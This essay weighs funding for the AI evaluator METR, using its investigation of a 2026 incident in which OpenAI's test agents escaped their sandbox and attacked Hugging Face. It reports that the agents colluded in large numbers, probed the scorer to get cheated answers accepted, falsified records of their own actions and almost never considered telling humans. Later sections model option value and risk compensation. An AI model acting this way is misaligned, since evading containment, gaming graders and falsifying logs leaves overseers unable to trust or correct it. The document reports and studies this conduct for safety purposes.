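Donors who fund an independent evaluator of AI companies pay partly for its readiness. METR, the nonprofit that helped design policies like Anthropic's, had been building staff and experience for more than three years when OpenAI asked it to help investigate an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents. The attack also prompted a serious argument that such spending should not count as risk reduction, because companies do less for safety when others do more.

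### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. METR describes 2023 as its first full year of operation. That September the team announced it would become a separate nonprofit, and in December it renamed itself METR.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The initiative raised about $38 million for METR and RAND to test for dangerous AI abilities, and METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A year later, METR was seeking around $5 million for each of three lines of work, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By 14 August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That money came too late to pay for much of the work on the attack, which relied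 on staff and methods that earlier donors had funded.

METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. In November 2026 it listed 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams.

By the summer of 2026 METR also had experience working inside AI companies. In March one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. In May it published a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it use their most capable internal models. The assessment's main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

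### The attack and the two reports

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood started work at OpenAI that evening and spent six days there over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

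METR had publicly proposed such investigations the day before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wanted outsiders to answer, including whether the agents had deceived people, whether their training had caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could come first.

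OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers the period from the first signs of trouble in May to the changes the company made afterwards. The outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is more than twice as long but deals mostly with the week of 7 to 13 July.

### What the outsiders added

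The most useful addition was a different account of the motive. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. If the agents had only been after the answers, OpenAI could have solved much of the problem by hiding the answers better. Agents that try to mislead whoever checks their work are a harder problem, because people need accurate records to supervise them.

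METR also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined contained false entries. The false entries it saw were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents meant to fool the scorer, but people would have read the same records.

The outside evaluators also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's search found only three to six cases of an agent even briefly considering telling a human, a count that Platformer highlighted from the report. Forlini complains that OpenAI never published the instructions it gave the agents, but METR describes them. OpenAI told each agent to solve its task in one specified way and warned that any other way would fail, so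 vague instructions are a poor explanation for the cheating.

Cotra, one of the investigators, had followed the public reporting and still misunderstood the attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had wrong when she started: the number of agents, how much they communicated, their motive, their willingness to fail their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to falsify records. OpenAI itself revealed some of this at a conference on 5 August, so outside investigators can't be credited with the whole list. The motive and the falsified records are the findings most likely to have depended on them.

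The investigation had serious limits. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary under the same title that it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned fixes. METR had proposed including the fixes, and whether they work matters more for future risk than the agents' reasoning in July. The team had far too much material to read, so it relied for much of the analysis on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

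OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also says it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but it stands by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside evaluators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators get, by law if necessary.

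### Which decisions cite the investigation

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". It does not say which conclusions changed.

OpenAI changed a good deal after the attack. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It attributes the new safeguards to the attack and to the abilities of its next model, so it would probably have made most of these changes without METR.

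IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation of OpenAI's role in the attack and sent the company 16 questions. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the attack on 30 September. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers METR's investigation alongside a California bill on independent verification. None of these is a decision that cites METR's investigation as a reason, and no law or company rule appears to do so yet.

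A later project may matter more. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. If OpenAI fixes weaknesses it would otherwise have missed, it will be easier to argue that this work reduced risk than to argue the same of anything that followed from the August report.

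### What readiness is worth before an incident

An evaluator can be worth funding even if nobody has needed it yet, because it allows a better decision after bad news. Economists call this *option value*:

> option value = expected value of the best choice after learning − value of the best choice now

Suppose there is a 30% chance of an incident that exposes a weakness in an AI company's controls. Tightening the controls would then lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If there is no such weakness, tightening them takes staff away from more useful safety work and raises the risk by 0.05 points. These figures are invented. A company that has to choose now would get, on average,

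> 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.05 = −0.005 points

of risk reduction from tightening its controls. It should leave them alone, which is worth zero. Now suppose an evaluator is ready to work out what went wrong if the incident happens, and that nobody else could do so in time. The company can then wait, and tighten its controls only if it needs to:

> option value = (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0) − 0 = 0.03 points.

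Before any incident, the evaluator has an expected value of 0.03 points. The realised reduction is zero unless the incident happens and the company acts, in which case it rises to 0.1. Gavi's emergency vaccine stockpiles have the same kind of value.

The option is worth less when acting early does little harm. If unnecessary tightening raised the risk by only 0.02 points, tightening now would be worth 0.016 points and the option 0.014. If unnecessary tightening did no harm, the company should tighten its controls today, and the evaluator would add no value.

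The 0.03-point figure also assumes that the company gives the evaluator access and acts on the evaluator's findings. METR had no power to make OpenAI give it access. If there were only a 50% chance that a company would do both, the option would be worth 0.015 points. METR is also an example chosen after the event, so a donor estimating what evaluators are worth in general has to include those that nobody ever calls.

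The strongest argument that METR has option value is its speed. Its staff were inside OpenAI nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and nobody could have founded an evaluator and earned an AI company's trust in that time.

Some people extend the option-value argument to any safety research whose value is uncertain, on the grounds that a programme is easier to stop than to start. A reader of one such defence on the EA Forum thought the opposite was often true, since people who are paid to do something are hard to stop, especially when outsiders can't judge the work. This seems a fair warning about evaluators too, because the option to fund them is worth less if the funder can't later stop.

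### Safety effort as a thermostat

In September 2026 a writer on the EA Forum argued that companies and governments cancel out much of what safety donors pay for. In this argument, safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company will fund it until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. If a donor pays for work that the company would have funded anyway, the company keeps the money and may spend it on capabilities. The writer thinks the donor has then achieved roughly nothing, though the harm from the extra capabilities spending is small because safety budgets are small.

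The rest of the argument is that alarming behavior by an AI system makes people more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort makes alarming events less common, so people relax and the effort falls again. On this view, a donor who pays to make current models behave better leads other people to put less effort into safety, much as a fire in a room leads a thermostat to turn the heating down.

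The writer adds that if governments will agree on a treaty only after a frightening incident, preventing smaller incidents may even do slight harm, because the treaty could then come too late.

OpenAI's response to the attack fits the first half of the cycle well, because the company could have done more beforehand and did so once the danger was obvious. It called the attack a "warning shot", moved staff to safety and security, gave more computing power to monitoring and delayed its own training runs. It already had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not used them on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

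There is much less evidence for the second half, in which effort falls because things have gone well. The attack is too recent to provide any.

The same events show that the adjustment can be slow. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. METR also published its warning about rogue deployments in May. OpenAI kept running the tests without the monitors. The writer accepts that the adjustment is delayed and uneven, but still expects effort to move towards the level that people think the warning signs justify.

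That level may be wrong, since people react to the danger they can see. Cotra worries that future agents will be better at hiding what they do and that this attack may be the last clear warning. If so, effort could fall while risk rises. An evaluator who can find hidden misbehaviour would then be more valuable, because people would otherwise underestimate the danger.

The writer exempts very ambitious alignment research and ways of verifying a treaty from the argument, because companies have little commercial reason to fund either and neither makes today's models look safer. Policy advocacy is also exempt, although companies may respond with more lobbying. The writer thinks the lobbying would at least cost them money, and that advocates with a plan ready could have a lot of influence after a large incident.

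The argument applies only partly to METR's investigation. A company can hire consultants, as OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, but it can't produce an independent account of itself. Publishing what happened also makes a warning sign more visible. The writer mentions a friend in Germany who finds that politicians are often shocked when he explains the attack in detail. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that detail matters. However, METR's work on OpenAI's monitoring should prevent some incidents, and the argument does apply to work of that kind.

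### When safety work backfires

If the thermostat argument is right, other people will do less safety work. They might also take more risks. Drivers in safer cars, for example, may drive faster, which economists call risk compensation. The economist Philip Trammell has built a simple model of it for AI.

In the model, outsiders first do an amount S of safety work. A single company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, and does no safety work of its own. The chance that humanity survives is

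> chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

More capable systems are more dangerous, and safety work makes any given system less so. The company chooses C to maximise

> e^(−C/S) × (C + a)

A catastrophe is worth zero to the company, and *a* is how much it values life without AI. If *a* is positive, the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe. The best choice for the company is

> C = S − a

or zero if S is smaller than *a*. Each extra unit of safety work therefore leads the company to deploy one more unit of capability.

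The next table shows how the risk of catastrophe changes when outsiders double their safety work from 2 to 4. The numbers only illustrate the formula. In the last row, the company can't build anything more capable than it already has.

| Company's view of life without AI | Risk before | Risk after, if C stays the same | Risk after the company responds | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
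| Worse than catastrophe (a = −1) | 78% | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| As bad as catastrophe (a = 0) | 63% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| Better than catastrophe (a = 1) | 39% | 22% | 53% | 178% |
| Better than catastrophe (a = 1), C at its limit | 39% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

The third row is uncomfortable because nearly everyone prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. A company with that preference deploys little or nothing when safety is poor, so the risk is low. Safety work can increase the risk by making deployment worth the gamble. Similarly, if planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once people were flying about as much as they wanted to, further safety improvements saved lives, as in the last row.

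Safety work therefore backfires in this model when two conditions hold. The company must prefer no AI to a catastrophe, and fear of a catastrophe must be making it deploy much less than it otherwise would. One reader doubted the second condition because AI companies did not seem to be holding back much. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought this could easily change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

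OpenAI's decision in the summer of 2026 to postpone its largest planned training run is a small sign of that change, because better safeguards would have let the run start sooner. But one postponed run doesn't show that fear of a catastrophe was making OpenAI build far less than it otherwise would have.

The model also covers only work that makes a system safer. A law that limits how capable a system may be does not give the company a reason to deploy more, and neither does an evaluator who shows the company that the risk is higher than it thought. Much of METR's work is of this second kind. By contrast, when safety work looks more effective than it is, the company deploys more in response to an improvement that never happened.

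### How much other people cut back

Suppose that other people's responses cancel a share *k* of a programme's benefit, either because they do less safety work or because they take more risks. Then

> reduction after others respond = reduction before they respond × (1 − k)

The invented training programme was expected to reduce the risk by 0.044 percentage points. That reduction falls to 0.033 points if *k* is 25% and to 0.022 if *k* is 50%. At 100% the programme achieves nothing, and at the 178% in the table it raises the risk by 0.034 points. If an evaluator's report leads a company to do more on its own, *k* is negative, and a *k* of −50% would increase the reduction in the option-value example from 0.03 points to 0.045.

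*k* is a share of the risk reduction, which may differ from the share of the money. If a donor funds $1 million of research on deceptive models and a company therefore stops $1 million of work on offensive language, the cutback offsets the full donation in dollars but hardly any of the risk reduction. *k* should not be applied to an estimate that already deducts work the company would have done anyway, because that would count the same loss twice.

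Slow adjustment lowers *k* even if the offset is eventually complete. Suppose other people cancel everything the programme's recruits achieve, but only three years after each piece of work. If the critical period comes at year 5, the recruits have been working for exactly three years and all 0.03 points remain. If it comes at year 10, only the last three years of work still count, which leaves 0.03 points instead of 0.08. The expected reduction is

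> 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.024 points,

so *k* is about 45%, not 100%. An early critical period leaves even less time for other people to cut back. Cotra thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.

Nobody has estimated *k* for AI safety. The best-known evidence is about cars. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset most of the benefit of new safety features. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no offset, while studies of professional stock-car racing found a large one. Racing drivers gain much more than ordinary drivers from going slightly faster. Competing AI companies may be more like the racing drivers, but this analogy doesn't give a value for *k*.

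A direct test would track a company's spending on a safety problem before and after donors start funding similar work, and compare it with spending on a problem that donors ignored. The test would have to run for years. Trammell points out that a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little, because companies may take much longer to respond.
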